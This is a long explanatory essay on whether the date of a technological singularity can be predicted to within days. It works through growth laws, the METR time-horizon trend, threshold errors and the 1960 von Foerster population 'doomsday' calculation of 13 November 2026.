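# Can the date of the technological singularity be predicted to within days?

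## What does it mean to predict the date of a singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, changes the world faster than people can follow or foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea most of its present form. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that technology would soon produce entities more intelligent than people, and that progress would then run much faster as these entities created still more intelligent ones in still less time. He credited earlier thinkers, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good. Von Neumann had spoken of accelerating progress as approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965, Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in which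 a machine that surpassed people at everything would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better one.

People have been predicting dates for the singularity for decades. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045. A 1960 paper gave a single day, Friday, 13 November 2026.

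Others now say the singularity has already happened. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity as of 1 January. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports the business figures behind this claim. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through a Stripe service had more than doubled, new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity had begun. He used the word differently, to mean AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace, and his evidence came from mathematics, biology and robotics. Clark (2026) reprinted the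 speech in *Import AI 477*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected to such announcements when Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman made theirs. He wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, humans merged with computers, and Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and found that the world of 2026 met none of them. Marcus and the Collisons could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether 1 January is a defensible date, because company formation can double in a year when nobody builds Good's machine.

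### The word in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value or stops behaving well. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. If x is the time left until some date, the same formula describes a quantity that reaches infinity on that date. For example, a quantity equal to 100 divided by the number of years remaining until 2050 is 10 at the start of 2040, 20 at the start of 2045, 40 in the middle of 2047 and 80 in the autumn of 2048. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before 2050. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the formula reaches infinity is called its pole.

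Exponential growth looks similar on a chart, but its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, stays the same. The quantity becomes enormous but remains finite on every date, so an exponential curve has no pole. Predicting a date from it requires someone to choose a threshold for the quantity to reach.

No population or computer network can reach infinity, so a formula must stop describing real growth by the date of its pole. Growth might slow before then, with nothing dramatic happening on the date itself. Vinge's singularity doesn't require infinite growth. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was its essence, and that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity. A pole in a growth formula and a technological singularity are therefore separate ideas, and neither implies the other.

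### Three schools and what each implies for a date

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the competing ideas into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the accelerating change school, which holds that technological change leads to faster change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict "with fair precision" when a new technology or a milestone such as the creation of AI will arrive. It is the only school he described that claims to predict dates, though "fair precision" is far less exact than a specific day.

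Vinge's own school is the event horizon. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from the past, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict what comes after them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. The strong claim covers only what follows the arrival of such minds, so it doesn't rule out forecasting the date. Vinge gave a window of years for the arrival, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He doubted that the exact timing could be predicted because he thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

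The intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, focuses on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and once technology can improve intelligence, the improved minds make the next improvement. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. Yudkowsky added that the path need not be a smooth exponential. The condition for an explosion is exact, but it doesn't specify when AI research will meet it.

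Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might make a prediction for 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the event horizon claim, because the forecaster is guessing what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors, far faster than a curve based on human research would predict.

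A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by using the smooth curve only up to the moment of arrival and making no claim about what comes later. That works if AI doesn't contribute to its own development before then. Clark says it already does, and if its contribution is large, the curve bends before the point the forecaster wants to date.

Some definitions of the singularity identify a date but imply little else. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition from the Extropians, a group of futurists, in which the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what would follow from that, and saw no answer. A practical drawback is that people could recognise such a moment only some time after it had passed.

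### What "within days" can mean

Predicting the singularity "to within days" means giving a date that turns out to be no more than a few days off. The literature also uses days to measure the length of a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A takeoff is "hard" if it is very fast and "soft" if it is gradual. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define its speed as the time between the first AI near the human level and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. They suggest months, weeks or days for a fast takeoff and years or decades for a slow one. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

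All of these are durations rather than calendar dates, a difference that Bostrom's model of takeoff illustrates. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. With figures for both, one could calculate how long the system would take to get from one level to another, but the equation doesn't include the date on which this would start.

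Even if the takeoff lasts only days, its date may not be predictable to within days. Vinge gave a window of 26 calendar years for the arrival, yet wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Similarly, earthquakes last seconds, but nobody can predict the day of the next large one. A slow takeoff could also have a predictable date. Astronomers can predict the spring equinox to the minute years ahead, although the weather takes weeks to warm. In the same way, computing power might pass some critical level on a foreseeable day and transform the world over the following thirty years.

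How much a date means depends on how long the singularity takes. If it took an afternoon, everyone could agree afterwards on when it happened. But if it took twenty years, the date would depend on which moment people chose to count, so two forecasters who expected the same events could name days a decade apart.

### Driver, threshold and trigger

To calculate a date, a forecaster needs a driver and a threshold. The driver is the quantity or process that the forecaster assumes will cause the singularity. Forecasters have used computing power, population and automated AI research. The threshold is the level of the driver at which the forecaster assumes the singularity begins. The trigger is the event that starts the singularity. In a calculation from a trend, the trigger is the driver crossing its threshold, but a trigger could also be a scientific breakthrough or somebody's decision.

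In a kettle, for example, temperature is the driver and 100 degrees is the threshold, so with a steady flame anyone can work out when the water will boil. We know that threshold because people have boiled water before, but nobody has observed a singularity, so any threshold for it is a supposition. Shivam proposes a yes-or-no threshold that people could in principle check, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own successor without a human directing the work. In practice, recursive self-improvement seems to come in degrees. Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of it, which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously.

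Recent AI forecasters probably cite the time horizon more than any other driver. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an AI model is expected to succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since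 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

Time horizons differ between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is between five and seven doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, two people who agreed on the threshold and the growth rate would compute dates three to four years apart if one measured software tasks and the other measured operating a computer by sight.

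Which tasks should count remains unsettled, even after the newest measurements. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

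### Precision, accuracy and probability

Precision is how narrow a prediction is, and accuracy is how close it comes to what happens. "Friday, 13 November 2026" is precise to the day, whether or not anything happens then. "Between 2005 and 2030" is far less precise but much more likely to be right. A formula can turn any starting value and growth rate into a specific day, or even an hour with enough decimal places, but the accuracy of the result depends on whether the starting value, the growth rate and the formula are correct.

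METR's estimates of time horizons can be very uncertain. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval, the range of values that the data reasonably allow, ran from 5 hours to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or about 3.7 doublings. Moving from one end of the range to the other shifts any date calculated from it by more than two years if the doubling time is seven months, and by about 15 months if it is the four months that Newsroom America gives. Both calculations assume that the trend will hold and that the threshold is the right one.

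A forecast can express this uncertainty as an interval of dates or, better, as a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible date. If the probability is spread evenly over Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, the event has about one chance in 1,350 of falling in any particular week. Someone who predicts it to within days must put nearly all of the probability on one week, and needs a reason strong enough to rule out the rest.

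Unlike a single date, a distribution can allow for the possibility that the event never comes. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimated the probability of a singularity without naming a year. He split the event into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years; those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent; and the world changes beyond recognition. He then multiplied the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first and of the third given the second. Nielsen allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last, which gives a range from 0.2% to just over 70%. More moderate views gave roughly 1 to 50%. A reader objected that if every step gets a middling range, the answer depends on how many steps are counted. The objection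 has some force and makes the range look even less secure.

Nielsen avoided extreme probabilities because people tend to be overconfident. In one experiment he cites, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Researchers can measure overconfidence about spelling because people spell many words. A first singularity would happen only once, so we can't check a forecaster who is certain of the day against a record of earlier singularities, and the case for the date rests on the assumptions used to predict it.

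## Why does an exact date depend on assuming one driver?

Nobody can calculate a singularity directly, so forecasters use a measurable driver instead, traditionally computing power. The economist William Nordhaus describes the hypothesis as the idea that growth in computation and AI crosses "some boundary", after which economic growth accelerates sharply. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-range technology forecasts, traces similar reasoning from Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. According to this reasoning, computer hardware has grown exponentially, so technology in general must be growing exponentially too, and will continue to do so until people can barely understand or control it.

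To predict the day of the singularity, a forecaster chooses a driver, measures its present level, assumes a law by which it grows, assumes a threshold, and solves for the date on which the driver reaches it. The forecaster can check the present level by measurement and the growth law against data up to today. But the choice of driver, the threshold, and the growth law's continuing to hold are assumptions, and any mistake in them carries over to the date.

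### The formula and its errors

Suppose the driver grows exponentially. If its present level is L and its doubling time is T, its level after a time t is L × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives:

t = T × log₂(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. If the threshold is eight times the present level, three doublings remain, and with a doubling time of 18 months the date is four and a half years away. A hyperbolic growth law doesn't need a separate threshold, because the date is its pole, the time at which the formula goes to infinity.

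If the assumed threshold is wrong by a factor k, the date moves by T × log₂ k, where T is the doubling time. A threshold twice as high as the forecaster thought delays the date by one doubling time, whether the date is two years away or forty. Waiting therefore doesn't reduce this error unless people learn something new about the threshold. An error in the present level has the same effect in the opposite direction.

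The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so a rough estimate of the threshold is enough to predict the decade. At a doubling time of 18 months, a threshold wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years. But predicting the date to within three days requires knowing the threshold to within about 0.4%. At a doubling time of 89 days, the threshold can be off by about 2.4%, because a faster-growing driver increases by a larger percentage in three days.

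An error in the doubling time, T, is multiplied by the number of doublings left before the threshold. If T is off by one day, the predicted date is off by ten days when ten doublings remain, and by less as the threshold gets closer.

The doubling time also needs an exact definition when growth is speeding up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which AI accelerates AI research, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. They get three different poles from a nominal doubling time of 4.5 months, depending on how it is defined. The pole is 19.0 months away if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, 16.7 months away if a doubling would take 4.5 months at the starting growth rate without acceleration, and 11.5 months away if the starting growth rate is 1/4.5 per month. The choice of definition alone can therefore move the predicted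 date by more than seven months.

### Eder's estimate of 2003

In January 2003, Dani Eder made a calculation of this kind on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. His driver was the price of computing power. He expected the singularity to follow from an "economic crossover", when computers became cheaper than human brains for general design work. He valued a computer that did the work of one design engineer around the clock at about $3 million, and estimated the computing power of a brain at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a crossover price of $30,000 per teraflop if the brain needs little computing power, and $30 if it needs a lot. Eder thought these prices were 5 to 20 years away. He added seven years for people to put the computers to use and arrived at a range of 2015 to 2030.

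The width of Eder's range comes entirely from the brain estimate. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which take 15 years at 18 months each. The same rate fits the near end of his range. If the price halves every 18 months and takes five years to fall to $30,000, it must have started at about $300,000 and would reach $30 after 20 years. Eder's arithmetic is consistent, but to name a day he would have needed to know the brain's computing power to within 0.4%.

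Michael LaTorra, posting as mike99 (2003), replied in *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it") that the economic approach was reasonable, but that the guesses about computing power, price and deployment were too uncertain to narrow the range much. He especially doubted the seven-year estimate, since the new machines might become useful much faster than personal computers had. As evidence, he cited a *Scientific American* article about genetic programming, in which software improves designs by a process modelled on evolution. Such software, running on 1,000 Pentium chips, had reinvented patented circuits.

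LaTorra's objection about deployment is a good one, but its effect on Eder's range depends on how precisely the deployment time is known. If deployment took exactly two years, the range would shift to 2010 to 2025 without widening. If it could take anywhere from zero to seven years, the range would widen to 2008 to 2030. The circuits raise a different problem, because the software did some design work on a machine with far less computing power than Eder's estimate for a brain. If computers can take over design one kind of task at a time, the power of a whole brain may be the wrong threshold.

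Other writers set that threshold differently. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, some optimists thought hardware 100 to 1,000 times better than what existed would be enough to match human complexity, sometime between 2005 and 2030. Others believed that the brain processes information at the level of the cell, which would raise the requirement. If hardware doubles every 18 months, going from 100 to 1,000 times better takes about five years, which explains only a fifth of the optimists' 25-year range. The rest would require slower growth or a further delay, such as the time needed to write the software.

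### The calculation with METR's figures

METR's researchers carried out all five steps in an early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. They took the time horizon on software tasks as their driver, measured it at about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumed that it would keep doubling every seven months. Their threshold was one month of human working time, or 167 hours.

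They chose a month for two reasons. Richard Ngo, who writes on AI forecasting, had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would necessarily surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees start to finish onboarding and become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might learn the background to a job as they do. These are good reasons for a threshold of about a month, but they don't favor 167 hours over 120 or 250. Raising the threshold from 120 hours to 250 delays the date by more than seven months.

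Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about 53 months, from early 2025 to the middle of 2029. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is also mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They calculated the interval by randomly perturbing their data 10,000 times for each source of noise. It doesn't include future changes in the trend or doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, which they say cause most of their uncertainty. They also warned that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, if it continued, would move the central estimate to 2027 or even late 2026.

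More recent measurements bring the threshold closer. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from 16 hours, a working month is 3.4 doublings away. In January, METR (2026) had published three doubling times, which differ according to the first year of data included:

| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
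|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 665 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 440 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 300 days |

The choice of starting year alone moves the date by a year. With 2023 as the starting year, METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 362 to 545 days. Predicting the date to within three days would require knowing the doubling time to within 0.9 days. A chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from METR's results file with data to April 2026, gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days instead of 130.8, which moves the date by six days.

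The starting level is even less certain. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 240 days at 89 days per doubling. METR's January interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about 186 days at the same rate. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, said in METR's note on the measure's limits that he had no idea whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Those two values are 80 days apart.

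Some of the uncertainty comes from decisions about method. In March, METR (2026) examined how its results depend on such decisions, after correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. Assuming a doubling time of 89 days, the table below converts into days the changes METR reports and two changes implied by the findings of Kwa and colleagues.

| Change of method | Effect on the measured horizon | Shift in the date |
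|---|---|---|
| Correcting the mistake | up to 20% lower | up to 29 days later |
| Fitting another reasonable success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 55 days later |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 66 days later |
| Averaging people's times arithmetically instead of geometrically | about 25% higher | 29 days earlier |
| Requiring 80% success instead of 50% | about 5 times lower | 207 days later |
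| Timing people who already know the code | 5 to 18 times lower | 207 to 371 days later |

The last row reflects an experiment in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. A forecaster could reasonably measure either group but has to choose one, and even the smallest change in the table moves the date by weeks.

These problems matter much less for predicting the decade. Kwa and colleagues noted that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within ten years to AI agents that can do a large share of software tasks that take days or weeks. At seven months per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the date by just under two years.

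### The growth law

The calculations so far have assumed that exponential growth continues. In an email, *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) labelled a forecast of 2020 "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning that it applied only if progress continued at the same pace and no singularity came first. Most published dates depend on a similar condition but aren't labelled that way.

METR defends its exponential by arguing that it fits models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes this, using a model that splits capability into a base component and a reasoning component. An S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, gave the lowest error of the three types tried, and it plateaus in the near future. If that plateau lies below the threshold, the curve never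 reaches the threshold and so gives no date.

The evidence for the plateau is weak. By the paper's own account, the comparison of fits isn't rigorous, because its model has more parameters than METR's. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added about three months after the paper appeared, reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. But the evidence for continued exponential growth has the same weakness, since data from the steep part of a curve can't show how long the steep part will last.

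Growth could also become faster than exponential. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that this will happen eventually, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures timelines model, which he discusses, has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. METR says that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

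The growth law could also change over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path that begins with an exponential phase driven by human research. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. A forecaster who fitted one curve to the first phase would predict the wrong date, even if the curve described current growth correctly.

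### More than one driver

Yudkowsky estimated in April 2000 that a singularity would take 10^15 operations per second, with at least a trillion bytes of memory, and added, "We'll have the hardware before we have the software." Casey Burkhardt, in *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"*, also treats hardware and software as separate problems that both need solving. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of hardware can't date the singularity, because the software will come later.

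Suppose several drivers each reach their own threshold at a different time. The singularity comes when the first driver reaches its threshold if any one is enough, or when the last one does if all are necessary. For example, if hardware will be ready in 2031 and software in 2038, the singularity comes in 2031 if either is enough and in 2038 if both are necessary. Someone who knows only the hardware date can conclude only that the singularity comes no later than 2031 in the first case and no earlier than 2031 in the second.

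The choice of rule matters even more when the dates are uncertain. Suppose three independent drivers each have a 50% chance of reaching their thresholds by 2035. The chance of a singularity by then is 87.5% if any one driver is enough, but 12.5% if all three are necessary. The evidence about each driver is the same in both cases, and further measurement of the drivers would not show which rule is correct.

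Drivers can combine in other ways. When one process can start only after another has finished, their times add up, as in Eder's calculation, where seven years of deployment follow the fall in price. One driver can also substitute for another. In his reply to Yudkowsky's estimate, *Re: "Singularity Watcher" Website*, Robert Bradbury (2000) asked whether people would find more efficient methods as they came to understand what the system needed to do. Better software would then lower the hardware threshold while the hardware was still improving.

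If the threshold halves in a time S while the hardware doubles in a time T, the two meet after:

t = log₂(threshold / present level) / (1/T + 1/S)

If both times are 18 months, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes seven and a half years instead of fifteen. A forecaster who tracked only hardware would be off by seven and a half years, slightly more than the seven Eder allowed for deployment.

### Is a single driver really necessary?

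The formula above has two drivers, and it gives a date as exact as the formula with one. A model of the singularity with twenty drivers would also produce a day if someone supplied every growth law, every number and the rules for combining them. Similarly, astronomers predict eclipses to within seconds from the motions of the Earth and the Moon, including the pull of the Sun and the other planets. They can do this because they know the law of motion and have measured the positions very accurately.

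An exact date requires a complete model, and assuming a single driver is the easiest way to build one. One exponential driver needs three numbers: its present level, its doubling time and its threshold. Twenty drivers would need sixty numbers, plus an account of how the drivers interact. Assuming one driver is reasonable if the others make no difference, but leaving them out of the calculation doesn't show that they make none.

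Burkhardt suggests that forecasters may disagree because of small differences in their starting assumptions, and that recalculating with the best current figures might bring their predictions closer together or expose deeper inconsistencies. This would help show where forecasters disagree, but even if every prediction fell on the same day, the forecasters could all be assuming the same wrong driver or threshold.

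Even a complete model may not give an exact date, because the process itself may be random. In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random times, at a rate that rises as AI gets better. Suppose we know every parameter, each improvement doubles the AI's capability, and the first takes 4.5 months on average. The average time to the pole is then 19 months, but the middle 90% of outcomes ranges from just under 10 months to about 32. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts of real AI development. Randomness also makes it impossible to foresee the day of a breakthrough with a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of happening each week until it happens.

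Even when a single driver crosses its threshold on a known date, the singularity may not follow. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached Yudkowsky's figure of 10^15 operations per second in 2008. Someone who thought that speed was sufficient for the singularity could have predicted the exact day the hardware would reach it and still been wrong about the singularity. Yudkowsky himself did not think it was sufficient, because he expected the software to take longer.

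## How did a 1960 paper arrive at Friday, 13 November 2026?

The date comes from a calculation about human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity late in 2026. Their article appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960 with the full date in its title. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They used the word "singularity" only in its mathematical sense, and their argument does not involve machines more intelligent than people.

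### More people, faster growth

In the simplest population model, births minus deaths per head stays constant, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually add competition for food and space, which lowers growth per head as numbers rise, and the population levels off along an S-shaped "logistic" curve. This curve works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, but it had done badly for people. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, forecasters in the 20th century predicted a series of ceilings for the human population, and the population passed each one without pause.

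Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that people cooperate rather than compete. Because people can communicate, they can form coalitions, and a population that cooperates fully resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should be better at reducing dangers and improving living conditions, so growth per head would rise with the size of the population. They pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication as signs of this cooperation, but they offered the link between population size and growth only as a tentative hypothesis and relied on the data to support it.

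### How the growth law produces a date

Suppose that growth per head is proportional to the population N. Total growth is growth per head times the number of heads, so it is proportional to N squared:

dN/dt = aN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. If the population is N₀ at the start, then after t years:

1/N = 1/N₀ − at

The right-hand side reaches zero after 1/(aN₀) years, and N is then infinite. If τ is the number of years left until that date, the population is 1/(aτ). Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so with 66 years left the next doubling takes 33.

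*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) reports a calculation of this kind that von Hoerner made in 1975. With *a* equal to 5.0 × 10⁻¹² per person per year, he found that the pole was 54 years after 1972, again in 2026. That interval implies a 1972 population of about 3.7 billion.

The 1960 authors did not assume that the exponent was exactly two. They let growth per head rise as N to the power 1/k and left k for the data to determine:

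dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k), which gives N = K/τ^k

K is the population that the formula gives one year before the pole. If k is 1, this is the squared law. A larger k means weaker feedback, and as k increases, the equation approaches exponential growth. The formula has a pole for any finite positive k, so even weak feedback gives a date if it continues long enough.

The squared law may only approximate a more complicated one. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives it from a model in which growth per head rises exponentially with population. While the population is small on the model's scale, that rise is nearly linear, which gives a term in N². The approximation fails near the pole, where the population is large. The population also goes to infinity in the full equation, but sooner, because an exponential rises faster than a straight line. The simplified equation would therefore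 give the wrong date even if the underlying model were correct.

### The data and the fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, covering about 100 generations from the time of Christ to 1958. Some came from reference books such as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. The authors threw out estimates that they suspected of merely copying others, and a note at the end adds that they left the year 1958 out of the calculations. They then used least squares, a method that finds the curve with the smallest total squared error, to estimate three numbers:

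| Quantity | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Date of the pole | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K, the population one year before the pole | 179 ± 14 billion |
| k, the exponent | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. k is close enough to 1 that the squared law fits almost as well. The physicist Richard Fowler later reached the same law from his own analysis of population estimates, as he recounts in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983). The 1960 article mistakenly gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left, but its own formula makes it 0.50.

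The most important number for predicting the exact day is the error of five and a half years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) repeats the fitted values and says that their errors were not stated, but the 1960 paper gives an error beside each value. These errors are unlabelled but are presumably standard errors. If so, and if they follow a normal distribution, the pole had about a two-in-three chance of lying between the middle of 2021 and the middle of 2032. The chance that it lay within three days of 13 November 2026 was about 1 in 700, even assuming that the growth law was right and would continue to hold.

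The error is so large because the time left until the pole is 1/(aN₀). An error of 1% in the present population, N₀, therefore moves the date by 1% of the time left. In November 1960 there were 66 years to go, and three days is about 0.012% of that. Even if the authors had known a exactly, they would have needed to count the world's population to within about 350,000 people to predict the date to within three days.

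Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wrote that Charlemagne could have used their formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years and thought they were in a much better position because they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last data point. The 4 percent is 69 years as a share of two millennia. Measured by growth, the extrapolation is much longer, because the fitted curve doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 but has to double infinitely many times between 1958 and the pole.

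Each of these errors is about 14% to 26% of the time that was left. If later errors were 15% of the time left, a forecaster could predict the pole to within three days only about three weeks beforehand, when the formula gives a population of roughly 3 trillion.

The authors also ran the curve backwards "for fun". It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. A growth law can evidently fit two thousand years of data and be useless outside them, so this one could also have failed when extended into the future.

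### Why a Friday in November?

The article does not explain how the authors got from 2026.87 to a specific day. The usual explanation is that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) calls the choice of day a joke for that reason.

The fitted number does fall in the same week, however. Multiplying 0.87 by 365 gives 317.6, and 317.6 days into the year is the early afternoon of Saturday, 14 November. Because 0.87 is rounded to two decimals, it covers any time from late on 12 November to the morning of 16 November, a range that includes the birthday. In 2026 the birthday is also a Friday the 13th, a traditionally unlucky date that fits the paper's doomsday theme.

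A fitted date would land that close to a given birthday by chance about one time in a hundred. The authors may have noticed a coincidence and made a joke of it, or they may have chosen the second decimal with the birthday in mind, since an error of 5.5 years left them plenty of room. Either way, the data give no reason to prefer 13 November 2026 to any other day that year.

Readers could easily miss that the date was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called 13 November the most likely date, but added that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity in 66 years. He wanted to draw attention to population growth. The paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on the population growing as it had for the previous two millennia, and the authors hoped that it would not. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so people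 would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level, and they mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

### The dispute in *Science*

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, and the authors replied to both, according to Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University in *Papers on World Population*. The demographer Ansley Coale was among the critics. Umpleby, who wrote about the dispute in 1987 and 1990, described it as one between demographers, who explain population growth by fertility and mortality, and natural scientists, who also consider people's ability to communicate and thereby enlarge their resources. He thought the demographers assumed stability where the natural scientists observed instability, and he compared the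 new theory to a scientific revolution.

The demographers' approach had one clear advantage because it treated births and deaths separately. Growth per head is the difference between the two, and either can change for its own reasons. The 1960 authors also began with fertility and mortality, but then replaced the difference between them with a function of population size. After that, a fall in births would show up only as a departure from the growth their formula predicted. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* lists other criticisms, including the formula's "suspicious simplicity" and the lack of a model to support it.

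In 1962 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a follow-up in *Science* on "projections" and "forecasts" in population studies. Demographers use "projection" for what follows if certain assumptions hold, and "forecast" for what someone expects to happen. By these definitions, the 1960 article's subtitle is a projection, though its title reads like a forecast. The projection was never refuted, because the population didn't keep growing as it assumed. But defending the date as a projection also removes most of its interest, since any formula that reaches infinity at a finite date gives a correct projection of that date if its assumptions hold.

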